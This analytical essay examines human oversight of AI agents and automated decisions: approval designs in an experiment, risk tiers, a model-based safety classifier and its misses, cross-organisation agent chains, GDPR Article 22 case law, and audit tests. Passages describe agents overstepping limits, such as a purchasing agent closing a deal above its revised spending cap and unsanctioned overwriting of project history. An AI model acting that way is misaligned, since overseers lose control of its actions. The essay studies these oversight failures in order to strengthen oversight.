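Even when rules are reliably enforced, people have to write ones that decide something. Yan tested whether people do this in an experiment with 113 people in the United States who didn't work in software. Each participant supervised an agent through the same simulated day of 18 actions, which involved email, a trip to the airport and some tidying up afterwards. The tasks required 11 of the actions. The other seven went beyond the request and included buying a $25 airport lounge pass, reading private messages and permanently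 deleting an old timesheet.

Each participant used one of three designs. Some approved or refused every action. Others worked with a model that allowed eight actions by itself and referred ten to them, including all seven that went too far. The rest wrote four rules in advance, one each for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data, and set each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never". Five actions fell outside those categories and ran automatically.

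| Design | Participants | Average requests for approval | Actions beyond the request that were blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 34 | 18 | 60% |
| Model review | 44 | 10 | 54% |
| Rules written by the user | 35 | 10.9 | 40% |

People who wrote rules blocked a smaller share of unrequested actions than people who approved every action. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 20.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1), or about 1.4 more unrequested actions getting through per person. The gap between rules and model review was 14.5 points, but it wasn't statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Nearly all the required actions went ahead in every design.

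The rules mostly postponed decisions, because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. As a result, participants were asked to approve 199 of the 245 unrequested actions in this group, and they approved 133 of those. Only 15 actions ran automatically because of an "allow" rule.

People had some reason to choose "ask". Three of the four categories contained both required and unrequested actions, so "never" could block a required airport ride along with an unrequested lounge pass. For private data, "never" would have blocked only two unrequested actions. Still, 23 of 35 people chose "ask" there, though they couldn't know in advance which actions would come up. Narrower rules, such as a spending limit or a list of approved recipients, might have settled more cases.

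People who had written rules approved 67% of the unrequested actions they saw, compared with 40% among people who reviewed every action. This difference is harder to explain. Selection could explain part of it, because people who chose "never" had already removed the actions they were most likely to refuse. But it can't explain all of it, because 60% of the unrequested actions ran even when those automatic refusals are counted. Perhaps people felt that their rules had already protected them, but Yan didn't test this.

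People may also have wanted some of the actions that went beyond their request. Of those asked to approve every action, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight, and many may have been glad of the call. But some approvals look like lapses. Before the simulated day, participants had said how the agent should handle some of the same actions. In 56 cases, a participant had answered "never" for an action but was later asked to approve it, and in 24 of those cases they did.

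The study used no real money or messages and lasted about 11 minutes. Yan also recruited more people for the rules group after the random assignment had ended, although the gap was similar in the original sample. The experiment compares three whole designs, so it can't isolate the effect of writing one's own rules. Still, it gives designers a good reason to show users, before they choose an "ask" rule, how often it will interrupt them.

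### Sorting actions by risk

Instead of using one placement for everything, an organisation can match the placement to the action. Surapani and colleagues propose three tiers:

- **Low risk:** the agent reads ordinary information with a narrow credential, and the system logs it.
- **Medium risk:** the service that receives the request checks whether this agent may do this for this user.
- **High risk:** the person who delegated the task approves again before the agent sends an external message, changes permissions, makes a payment, deletes something or releases software.

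*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts actions by how reversible they are and how much damage a mistake would do. The software blocks forbidden actions, allows safe ones and sends only the rest to a person.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts a veto window in the middle tier, which covers medium-risk actions. The agent notifies the user of an action and gives her, for example, 30 seconds to cancel it. The guide also says she can review the notification in her own time, which is hard to reconcile with a 30-second limit. If she is in a meeting and misses the notification, the action will go ahead without her review. A veto window suits actions she could also reverse later.

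The guide also suggests that software could learn from a user's habits and stop asking about web searches if she always approves them. This is sensible for searches, but if the software did the same for riskier actions, a user who clicks "approve" without reading would teach it to stop asking her.

Tiers can go wrong if they depend only on the type of action, because an action that only reads data can still be risky. Two of the unrequested actions in Yan's study involved reading bank transactions and private messages. Surapani and colleagues therefore want the risk score to include the sensitivity of the data and the actions that came before. They found no mechanism in the research they reviewed that limits what an agent can learn by combining many permitted reads. They based their tiers on a review of 89 sources and didn't test them on users.

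*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) scores the agent itself on 12 dimensions, including reversibility, whether actions form chains with possible domino effects, and control over other agents. An agent that only assigns work could score high on control because it directs many agents that act.

For the insurer, reading a claim would be low risk, correcting a billing code medium risk, and sending a denial letter high risk. These tiers can help the insurer choose which decisions a person should review, but the eight reviewers still couldn't read every denial carefully.

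### When a model does the reviewing

In Claude Code's auto mode, a person is the fallback. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. The program alerts the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session. If nobody is there to ask, it ends the session.

This saves the user from many interruptions, but she mostly hears about actions the classifier has already stopped. If the classifier wrongly allows a dangerous action, nothing prompts her to look. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For instance, a request to tidy up a proposed code change doesn't authorise overwriting the project's history.

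The fallback of asking a person to decide can also fail. The model in Yan's study referred every unrequested action to the participants, who approved 46% of them. A better model could have improved on that result only by blocking some actions outright or presenting them differently.

Adding a model reviewer also widens the system boundary. The people who choose which actions the reviewer blocks and which services it treats as trusted, and those who can replace its underlying model, belong inside the boundary because their choices affect the harm and they can change those choices. The user who once approved each action may have no say in these decisions.

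An organisation also needs a person to check what the reviewer lets through. A second model can help, but it may miss the same errors. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

Suppose the insurer used a second model to check its 1,200 daily flags, and it marked 200 of them as wrong, including 84 of the 120 that really were wrong. The eight reviewers could read all 200 carefully. If they made no mistakes, they would stop 84 wrong denials a day instead of 24.

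The other 36 would be among 1,000 flags that both models accepted. The reviewers have time for 40 more claims a day, so they could take a random sample of those flags and find about seven wrong ones in a five-day week. They could use these errors to correct the second model, but the insurer would already have posted most of the other wrong denials. The insurer would have moved some of its human oversight from individual claims to the model that checks them.

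### Chains that cross organisations

A person can stop only what their organisation controls. Suppose an insurer's agent tells a hospital's agent that it will probably refuse to pay for a scan, and the hospital's agent cancels the appointment. A reviewer at the insurer can stop the refusal but not the cancellation, which the hospital controls.

| Action | Who can stop it | Who has the log | Who can reverse it |
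|---|---|---|---|
| The insurer's agent sends the warning | The insurer, until the warning leaves | The insurer has the reasoning, and the hospital has only the message | Nobody, though the insurer can send a correction |
| The hospital's agent cancels the scan | The hospital | The hospital | The hospital, if the slot is still free |
| The insurer's agent pays the hospital by mistake | The insurer, until the payment clears | Both, in separate logs | The hospital, by returning the money |

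If a reviewer at the insurer discovers an hour later that the flag was wrong, she can stop her own company's agent, but she can't restore the appointment and may not even learn that the hospital cancelled it. The insurer's commands might have passed a controllability test limited to its own systems, but they would fail one that also covered whether the patient got the scan.

Stopping an agent is complicated even inside one organisation. Reid and colleagues recommend that shutting down a supervising agent should also shut down the agents it started, which could otherwise keep running unnoticed. Between organisations, each side has to agree in advance to act on the other's stop requests. Surapani and colleagues describe an illustrative chain across two organisations with no shared logs or identity system, where withdrawing an agent's authority in one had no effect in the other.

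Organisations often can't trace authority even within their own systems. In a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata, cited by Surapani and colleagues, only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their environments. Reid and colleagues suggest that partner companies sign their own records and add them to a shared log that nobody can alter unnoticed. Investigators could then follow a decision from company to company, though a signature doesn't prove the record is accurate.

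Reversing an agent's decision also needs an agreement. Reid and colleagues imagine a company that authorises its purchasing agent to spend up to $20,000, then cuts the limit to $10,000 while the agent is negotiating. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. The company can't cancel the deal by itself and has to use the marketplace's dispute process.

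A final check before the deal would have prevented this. Reid and colleagues also recommend clearance periods, when either side can withdraw before a transaction takes effect. For example, the hospital could wait a day before acting on the insurer's warning. This would give the reviewer time to veto, but the hospital would have to keep the slot reserved for a patient who might not use it.

A company may not notice when its chain starts to include agents it doesn't govern. If a patient uses her own agent to file an appeal, for example, that agent becomes part of the insurer's process, even if the insurer's managers still think of appeals as letters from people.

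### Fewer and weightier decisions

An overseer with ten minutes for a 50-step task has 12 seconds for each step. If she decides only five of them, she has two minutes for each, enough to read a short document or call a colleague, and she is less likely to approve from habit. Reid and colleagues support this kind of triage and recommend slowing the agents down or adding reviewers when there are still more cases than people can handle.

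In Yan's results, the people who made all 18 decisions blocked the most, so the results don't favour fewer decisions. They spent about eight seconds on each action. But a working day would involve many more than 18 actions, and Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands once they had seen 50 prompts. Requiring approval for every action may work best in a short session and get worse in a long one. Nobody has compared all five placements on the same long task.

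Some objections remain even if the person has more time for each decision. If the software puts a harmful action in the wrong tier, the person never sees it. Harm can also build up from small steps that each look routine. Someone who joins at step 47 has to rely on evidence that the agents selected in the first 46. The insurer's reviewer might read a well-argued denial without learning that an agent had failed to request the page of notes that contradicted it.

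People who see only the difficult cases also get out of practice. Reid and colleagues, like Bainbridge, recommend leaving some of the work to humans. This also lets the organisation compare human decisions with the agents'.

Requiring human approval before irreversible and external actions looks like the best default, combined with enforced bans on actions no agent should ever take and regular checks of routine work. The insurer would still have to decide which denials are serious enough to need approval. It could start with patients who haven't yet had their treatment, since a later payment can't undo a cancelled scan. Patients with a bill for a past blood test would then have to appeal before a person looked at their claim.

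## Where the law says the decision is made

A lawmaker who gives people rights against automated decisions has to define which step counts as the decision, and that definition is also a system boundary. At the insurer, the decision could be the model's flag, the reviewer's signature or the denial letter. The choice affects what a patient can find out, which company has to answer her, and whether the reviewer's involvement has any legal effect.

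### Article 22 and the signature

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) treats this as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it. Article 22 exempts decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. The organisation must still provide safeguards, which in the contract and consent cases include at least the right to obtain human intervention, give one's point of view and contest the decision. The person can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Decisions based on health data are subject to further limits.

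If the invented insurer operated in the EU, refusing to pay for a $900 scan would probably affect a patient significantly enough for Article 22 to apply. In version A, nobody reads 960 of the denials sent each day, so those are solely automated under any interpretation. In version B, a person signs every denial. If a signature were enough to make a decision human, all 1,200 denials would fall outside Article 22, and the insurer could take away its patients' rights by having staff spend 2.4 minutes or less on each claim.

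LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report produced with the law firm Shoosmiths, describes two legal functions of human review in the UK. Human review helps determine whether a decision is solely automated, and an organisation may also have to provide it to comply with data protection law. A review before the denial can therefore remove the patient's special rights, which include a review at her request. An insurer could benefit from a cheap review before the denial, because it might then not have to offer one afterwards.

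### The score that was already a decision

SCHUFA, a private German company, calculates how likely people are to repay loans and sends the scores to lenders. The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment, concerned a woman whose loan application failed after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held about her and to erase entries she said were wrong.

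SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms. It refused to disclose which factors it had used or how it had weighted them, because it considered this a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information, and that its customers made the decisions about contracts. Hesse's data protection authority rejected her complaint. She appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing a score could itself be an automated decision.

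If only the lender makes the decision, the score is a preparatory step. The CJEU saw that this would leave the applicant with nobody to ask for an explanation of the score. SCHUFA wouldn't have to give one, because it would have made no decision. The lender might have to explain its refusal, but it generally couldn't explain the score because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

The judges therefore worked through the three conditions in Article 22:

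- **There is a decision.** The GDPR doesn't define the word, and the judges found it broad enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness.
- **It is based solely on automated processing.** SCHUFA's scoring was automated, and nobody disputed that it was profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics.
- **It has a legal or similarly significant effect.** According to the Wiesbaden court, a bank that received too low a score refused the loan "in almost all cases".

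The Court of Justice of the EU held that producing a credit score is itself a decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Scoring is then lawful only under one of the article's exceptions. German law might have supplied one, but the Wiesbaden court had serious doubts because the relevant provision regulated the use of scores, not their creation.

The judges used a different boundary for each of the last two conditions. They considered only the steps up to the score when deciding whether the process was automated, so it made no difference whether a bank employee signed the refusal. To decide whether the score had a significant effect, they looked at what bank employees usually did with it.

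Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, observes that the result depends on a factual finding about how lenders use the score. The same score could be a decision when SCHUFA sends it to a bank that nearly always follows it, but only information when the bank weighs it against payslips and savings. SCHUFA couldn't tell which it was by inspecting its own software.

### The insurer's purchased model

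To apply the judgment to the insurer, an analyst first has to know who runs the model. The GDPR places most duties on the data controller, the organisation that decides why and how personal data are processed. If the insurer runs the vendor's software on its own claims, it is probably the controller for both the flag and the denial. It can't send the patient to another company for an explanation, although it may not be able to give one itself if the vendor keeps the model's workings secret. If the vendor keeps its own records on patients and sells the insurer a score, its position is closer to SCHUFA's, and a court could find that the vendor has made a decision.

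The judges' case involved three parties and a score that passed between two companies. It is less certain whether their reasoning extends to a model and a reviewer inside one company. But version B carries a similar risk to the one that worried them. The insurer could call the flag preparation and the signature the decision, even if the reviewers signed almost every flag without reading the claim.

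An analyst should be careful with "almost all cases", because people may agree with a machine for good reasons. If the insurer hired 40 reviewers who read every flagged claim and made no mistakes, they would still deny 1,080 of the 1,200 claims, or 90%. If the vendor improved the model until only one flag in 100 was wrong, the same reviewers would deny 99%. They would base each decision on the doctors' notes, but to an outsider they would appear to be following the model.

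The flag has effectively decided a claim if the reviewer would have denied it even had the flag been wrong. If she would have found the mistake, her agreement with correct flags doesn't show that the model made the decision. A court can't tell from the denial rate alone what she would have done.

### Uber's Risk team and Ola's scores

Eight months before the SCHUFA judgment, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on several cases brought by drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Like the claimant in SCHUFA, the drivers wanted information, and their right to some of it depended on whether the companies had made automated decisions about them.

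Across the Uber and Ola cases, the judges found automated decisions in the assignment of rides, pricing, driver ratings, fraud scores and deactivations. WageIndicator's *April 2023* lists Uber's "batched matching" of drivers and passengers, its upfront pricing and its calculation of drivers' average ratings. The Ola case, which WageIndicator also summarises, concerned a fraud probability score, an "earning profile" and the allocation of journeys. Another case concerned drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for suspected fraud.

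They therefore didn't start with the moment a driver lost his account. This makes sense, since a driver who gets worse journeys can lose income without being deactivated. The insurer's flag also has its own effect. In version B, a patient whose claim is wrongly flagged may wait weeks for a reviewer to open it, while the insurer pays unflagged claims straight away.

In the deactivation case, Uber argued that one or more people from its Risk team in Kraków had manually investigated each case after receiving a signal of possible fraud. According to WageIndicator, the judges found that Uber hadn't shown these investigations to be much more than "a purely symbolic act". Uber also gave no examples or figures for drivers whom the team had contacted after a first warning and a temporary block. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*, an entry in an EU agency's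 database, says the court rejected Uber's attempt to rely on a "human in the loop".

The ruling leaves open the possibility that the people in Kraków read some cases thoroughly, but Uber had to provide evidence of this and didn't. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's commentary, reports that Uber had wrongly refused information to three of the four drivers, but that the evidence was insufficient for the fourth. The same company can therefore win on one driver's claim and lose on another's, depending on what it can prove about each.

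Uber also couldn't rely on trade secrecy to refuse to disclose any of the information, because it hadn't argued that a complete refusal was necessary and proportionate. An insurer that bought a secret model might face the same problem, even if the secret belonged to its vendor.

BDK Advokati concludes that the person who intervenes must be authorised and competent to change the decision. The insurer's log of 1,200 signatures would be weak evidence that its reviewers meet this standard. Records of reviewers calling hospitals, requesting missing notes and releasing claims would be better evidence, though they wouldn't show whether the reviewers released the right claims.

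### What counts as meaningful involvement

The UK inherited the GDPR when it left the EU but has since changed its version. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The new provisions have applied since 5 February 2026. They aren't retroactive, as Erskine-Fox points out in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*.

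The UK also became more permissive about automated decisions. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* quotes the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, describing a change from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". For many decisions, an organisation therefore gains less by claiming that a human was involved. The insurer would still have a strong reason to claim this, because it uses health data. The law firm Wiggin's *Automated decision making ICO consults on guidance* notes that strict limits remain for such sensitive categories.

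Parliament didn't say exactly how much involvement is meaningful, but an organisation judging this must consider, among other things, how far it reached the decision through profiling. Ministers can also make regulations that classify kinds of involvement as meaningful or not. *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), the parallel part of the Data Protection Act for law enforcement, contains the same power. A minister could therefore change which decisions are "solely automated" even if the software and the reviewer's work stay the same.

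The ICO gives more detail in its draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), which it updated in March 2026 and opened for consultation. Wiggin reports that the draft gives "decision" a broad meaning that includes a "conclusion or outcome". A score might qualify, so the ICO could reach a result similar to SCHUFA's, although UK courts don't have to follow that 2023 CJEU judgment. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) for the draft says there is evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

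Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, a legal commentary, interprets the ICO as requiring that a person can influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority to change the outcome. An appeal would not meet this requirement because it comes after the decision takes effect. A patient who wins her appeal against a version A denial gets her money, but the appeals officer wasn't involved in the decision to send the denial letter.

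*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published in September by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, calls for a dedicated AI law and a new regulator. Legal Cheek's *MPs call for new AI law to protect human rights* (2026) reports the committee's view that a human in the loop isn't enough if that person lacks the information or independence to scrutinise the result. Crick writes that the committee wants reviewers to reach an objective view that isn't simply shaped by the system's output, and that they also need permission and practical power to act on it in the time available.

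These are only recommendations. The government has responded without committing to an AI bill and says it will keep the existing framework under review, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*.

California's privacy regulator finalised a more specific test in 2025, and businesses must comply with its rules on automated decisions from January 2027. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Technology falls outside that definition if a person knows how to interpret and use the output, analyses it with other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision. The rules apply to significant decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and health care services, though separate federal privacy law covers much of the data a US health insurer holds.

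| Source of the standard | What the person must know | What she must do | What power she needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber ruling, as BDK Advokati interprets it | Enough to be competent | More than a symbolic act | Authority to change the decision |
| UK Act | Not specified | Be involved in a "meaningful" way | Not specified |
| ICO's view, according to Chambers | Not specified | Take an active part before the decision takes effect | Authority to change the outcome |
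| Joint Committee on Human Rights (proposal) | Enough to scrutinise the output | Reach an objective view of her own | Independence |
| California | How to interpret and use the output | Analyse the output and other relevant information | Authority to make or change the decision |

A reviewer in version B could fail California's test in two ways. She may not have time to analyse the doctor's notes, and without a "pay" button she can only block a denial, which may not count as changing the decision.

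The committee's proposal is the most demanding because it concerns how the reviewer forms her opinion. A reviewer can have full authority and all the notes and still be swayed by the model's flag, much as the doctors in the heart-sound experiment gave up correct answers after seeing wrong advice. The proposal would also be the hardest standard to enforce, because an inspector can more easily check whether a screen has a "pay" button than whether a reviewer would have reached the same view without the flag.

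None of the tests in the table sets a minimum review time or a maximum number of cases per person. This is understandable, because a billing error and a disputed cancer treatment need very different amounts of time. But it means an insurer can formally give its reviewers the right powers and leave them too busy to use them.

### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

Under Article 22, human involvement can take a decision outside the special rules. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight for AI systems classified as high-risk. Baum and Laux argue that the two provisions require different things. People often read Article 22 as requiring someone whose contribution is necessary, while Article 14 requires someone who can correct the process. A reviewer who signs every letter could therefore satisfy a lenient reading of Article 22 while doing nothing to satisfy Article 14.

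Article 14 requires the company that provides a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
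- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

Article 26 adds that the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The vendor would therefore be responsible for a screen that lets reviewers understand and reject a flag, and the insurer for who the reviewers are. This division is sensible, but it can leave a problem that neither party addresses. For example, the vendor might design the screen for a 12-minute review while the insurer gives reviewers only 2.4 minutes.

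The clause on automation bias may achieve little by itself, because a reviewer who sees a vendor's warning on every screen may be aware of the bias and still follow a wrong flag. Chiodo and colleagues criticise Articles 14 and 22 more broadly for taking a simplistic view of human involvement. They want the law to recognise that letting someone stop a program is very different from letting them change its result.

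### Preparatory systems and the new dates

These duties apply only to high-risk systems, so the Act also has to define which systems are high-risk. Annex III lists uses that normally are, including credit scoring, as well as risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. The list doesn't clearly include paying or refusing a claim. Article 14 could therefore cover the model a private insurer uses to set a patient's premium but not the one it uses to flag her claims. If the insurer handled claims for a public health scheme, a separate entry on public benefits and services might apply.

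Article 6(3) then exempts some listed systems that don't pose a significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. There are four grounds for an exemption:

- the system performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work a person has already completed;
- it detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, and isn't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review;
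- it performs a task that is preparatory to an assessment.

The last ground resembles the argument that failed in SCHUFA, since a company could say that its score only prepares the file for the person who decides. But a listed system that profiles people always counts as high-risk, so SCHUFA's scoring, which was profiling, couldn't use the exemption. For a listed system that doesn't profile anyone, whether the exemption applies may depend on whether the system materially influences the decision.

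An insurer might use two programs in a listed process. One converts scanned bills into text, which is probably preparatory. The other sorts files so that staff read the most suspicious ones first. If staff never reach the end of the queue, the order determines which files anyone reads, though the developer might call this program preparatory too. Whether it influences the outcome therefore depends on staffing, which the developer may know nothing about. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its assessment, and it would be wise to include how many cases each person will handle.

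Most organisations don't have to meet these duties yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, delayed the high-risk rules for the uses in Annex III from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. The National Law Review reported both new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 22 of the GDPR has applied since 2018, so it is still the main EU provision for someone who wants to challenge an automated refusal.

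### Whether people can do what the rules ask

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 policies that require human oversight and argues that they often depend on abilities people don't have. As Crick summarises it, the evidence suggests that people can't reliably perform the required oversight, so the policies may give false reassurance about flawed or controversial algorithms.

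Green's second point is more serious for lawmakers. Ineffective oversight wastes some of the overseers' time, but it might also lead a government to adopt an algorithm it would otherwise have rejected, because officials believe a person will catch its mistakes. Green would therefore make agencies justify using the algorithm at all, and show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before they adopt it.

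The evidence doesn't support abandoning human review altogether. The Allegheny call screeners, who had independent information, caught some of their tool's mistakes. Green's criticism applies best to rules that require a human reviewer regardless of whether the reviewer has such information. An agency that followed his advice might well have kept the screeners.

In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Johann Laux responds to the same weakness by changing the institution around the overseer. He assumes that overseers can be incompetent or have bad incentives, just as drafters of constitutions assume that officials may misuse power. Democracies reduce this risk through measures such as limited terms, collective decisions and courts. The insurer could rotate its reviewers, have two people decide the most expensive denials, and let someone outside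 the claims department publish how many denials were wrong.

This is better than telling reviewers to concentrate, but if two reviewers each spent 12 minutes on the same claim, the team could read only 120 claims a day instead of 240. Rotation could even make oversight worse if it moved people just as they were learning how a particular hospital fills in its bills. Laux's approach still depends on somebody finding out which safeguards work.

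In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price want policymakers to specify what role the human should play. The roles they distinguish include correcting errors, justifying decisions, taking responsibility for them, slowing the process down, and helping people deal with the machine.

These roles require different people and different amounts of time. If the insurer wants its reviewers to correct errors, they need 12 minutes per claim, the doctor's notes and the power to pay. If it wants a reviewer to explain denials to patients, she should be able to discuss a particular bill by telephone, but she doesn't have to read all 1,200 claims. If the purpose is to slow the process down, a one-day delay before each letter might work as well as a person. And if the reviewer is mainly there to take responsibility, she could become what Elish calls a moral crumple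 zone, since her name is on 150 denials a day and she has no time to prevent the wrong ones.

A lawmaker could combine the three proposals by requiring the insurer to specify the reviewer's role, show evidence that people can perform it under the planned conditions, and have someone else check that they still do. This would be more work to enforce than requiring a signature, especially for small organisations. Regulators could begin with decisions that are hard to reverse, such as refusing to pay for a treatment the patient hasn't had yet.

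## How to test whether a reviewer has real authority

Aghion and Tirole's model of a boss and a subordinate gives a simple way to estimate how much authority a reviewer has. The subordinate investigates several possible projects and recommends one. The boss can overrule him, but she can improve on his choice only if she has found out for herself what the projects are worth. Otherwise she would probably pick something worse, so she does best to approve his recommendation. Whoever is informed therefore holds real authority.

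The boss's expected payoff is

EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E)

where

- E is the probability that she becomes informed;
- e is the probability that the subordinate does;
- B is her payoff from the project she would like best;
- α is the share of B she can expect from the project he likes best;
- g(E) is what it costs her, in time and effort, to become informed.

In the insurer's case, the reviewer corresponds to the boss and the vendor's model to the subordinate. The model always makes a recommendation, so e = 1. Nine flags in ten are right, so α = 0.9. Eight reviewers can carefully read 240 of the 1,200 flagged claims, so E = 0.2. If a careful review never goes wrong, the share of flagged claims that end correctly is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.92, and the other 8% are the 96 wrong denials a day. The reviewers decide the 20% of claims they read carefully, and the model effectively decides the rest, whether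 or not somebody signs them.

If a reviewer knows only that the model flagged a claim, she will be right nine times in ten by denying it, so she isn't necessarily lazy if she signs the denials without reading them.

According to Aghion and Tirole, a subordinate who expects his boss to overrule him puts less effort into finding good projects, so she has a reason not to check too much. The insurer can ignore this effect because its software doesn't lose motivation. Aghion and Tirole add that an uninformed boss approves everything only if she prefers her subordinate's proposal to nothing. If one possible project would harm her, she can withhold approval until he proves he isn't proposing it. A reviewer in version B could do the same by refusing to sign a denial until the software showed her the page of the doctor's notes that supported it.

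### Conditions for effective oversight

Being informed isn't enough if the reviewer's commands don't work or she is afraid to use them. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, give four conditions that an overseer must meet to reduce risk:

- **Causal power:** she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
- **Epistemic access:** she knows enough about her situation, including what could go wrong and what she could do about it.
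- **Self-control:** she can choose any of the available actions and follow through. Someone too sleepy or bored to pay attention lacks this.
- **Fitting intentions:** she wants to reduce the risk. A racist who oversees university admissions may meet the other three conditions and use them to do harm.

Sterz and colleagues warn about "pseudo-options", which only seem to let a person influence the system. A broken stop button is one example. The insurer's "release" button becomes another at 17:30, when the letter scheduler draws up its list.

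They also argue that meeting the first three conditions makes someone morally responsible. If the insurer's reviewers lack the time to understand a claim, they aren't responsible in this sense for the wrong denial, even though their names are on the letter.

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) start from the whole system instead of the overseer. They wrote mainly about autonomous weapons but meant the two conditions they propose to apply more widely.

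The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts that bear on them. A correct result isn't enough, because the system could reach it for the wrong reason. One image classifier distinguished wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the background, and it did well until someone showed it a husky in the snow. Testing tracking therefore requires asking what the system would do if the facts were different, such as whether it would still send a denial letter if the claim were payable.

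The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understand what it can do and appreciate their own moral responsibility for its effects. After the vendor's unannounced update, nobody at the insurer understood how the model treated one hospital's billing codes. The vendor's engineers may have understood it, but they may not have felt responsible for patients they would never meet. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, stresses that an organisation can't meet this condition by arbitrarily naming someone as responsible. That person also needs the training and technical means to act on that responsibility.

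A chain can satisfy tracking without giving its reviewers any authority, because it might respond to the reasons of its designers or of lawmakers. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that a chain can also be under meaningful human control and still serve bad goals. If managers wanted to refuse as many claims as possible, a chain that tracked their reasons perfectly would seriously harm patients. An auditor therefore has to decide whose reasons count before testing.

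### Five tests

These conditions are too general to audit directly. The insurer could use five more specific tests.

| Test | What it measures | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions check | Whether the reviewer could change the outcome, and what it would cost her | A missing command, too little time or evidence, or a penalty for disagreeing |
| Log analysis | What reviewers did with real claims | Decisions faster than anyone could read, or releases that didn't stop a letter |
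| Seeded errors | The share of known mistakes that reviewers stop | A catch rate too low for the harm at stake |
| Outcome comparison | Results with and without the reviewer | No improvement, or new mistakes that outweigh the ones she prevents |
| Stop drill | Whether a stop command works in practice | Letters that leave after the command |

Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, and describe three increasingly demanding ways to do this. In a handover, a person takes over when the system fails. In error detection, the person finds and corrects bad outputs. In synergy, the person and the system together do better than either would alone. A stop drill tests part of a handover, seeded errors test error detection, and an outcome comparison can test synergy. An evaluator can use the permissions check and the logs to find that oversight is impossible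 or isn't happening, but not to establish that it works.

### Checking permissions, time, information and penalties

Many company policies state that a human reviews AI output. A legal commentary on Mondaq, which publishes articles by law firms, argues that this statement leaves out what the reviewer sees, how long she has and whether she can disagree without penalty. The commentary distinguishes the stated control from the mechanism that carries it out and from the evidence that the mechanism worked. The permissions check tests the mechanism.

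An auditor sits beside a reviewer and uses her login to try every action on a dummy claim, checking whether the reviewer can open the doctor's notes, release the claim, get it paid, refuse to sign and ask for help. The auditor follows each action to the end of the chain, in the mail room as well as on the screen. The auditor also times a sample of careful reviews, reads the reviewers' targets and appraisals, and finds out what happened to the people who disagreed with the model most often.

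The main measure is the share of claims for which the reviewer has enough time, which is 20% at the insurer. The auditor should also compare the effort of disagreeing with the effort of agreeing. Suppose a denial takes one click, but a release requires a five-minute form. For a reviewer with 2.4 minutes per claim, each release would use up the time for about two other claims. Sterz and colleagues similarly note that having to explain her decisions may make an overseer more careful, but if she has to file a report only when she overrides the system, she may let a bad output through to avoid the report. The insurer could instead ask for reasons on a random sample of all decisions.

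The insurer fails the test outright if the reviewer has no command that changes the result, even if she does well on everything else. The missing "pay" button in version B counts as this kind of failure. The insurer also fails if she can't see the notes or if disagreeing lowers her pay. Giving her too little time is a partial failure, because she still has authority over the claims she manages to read.

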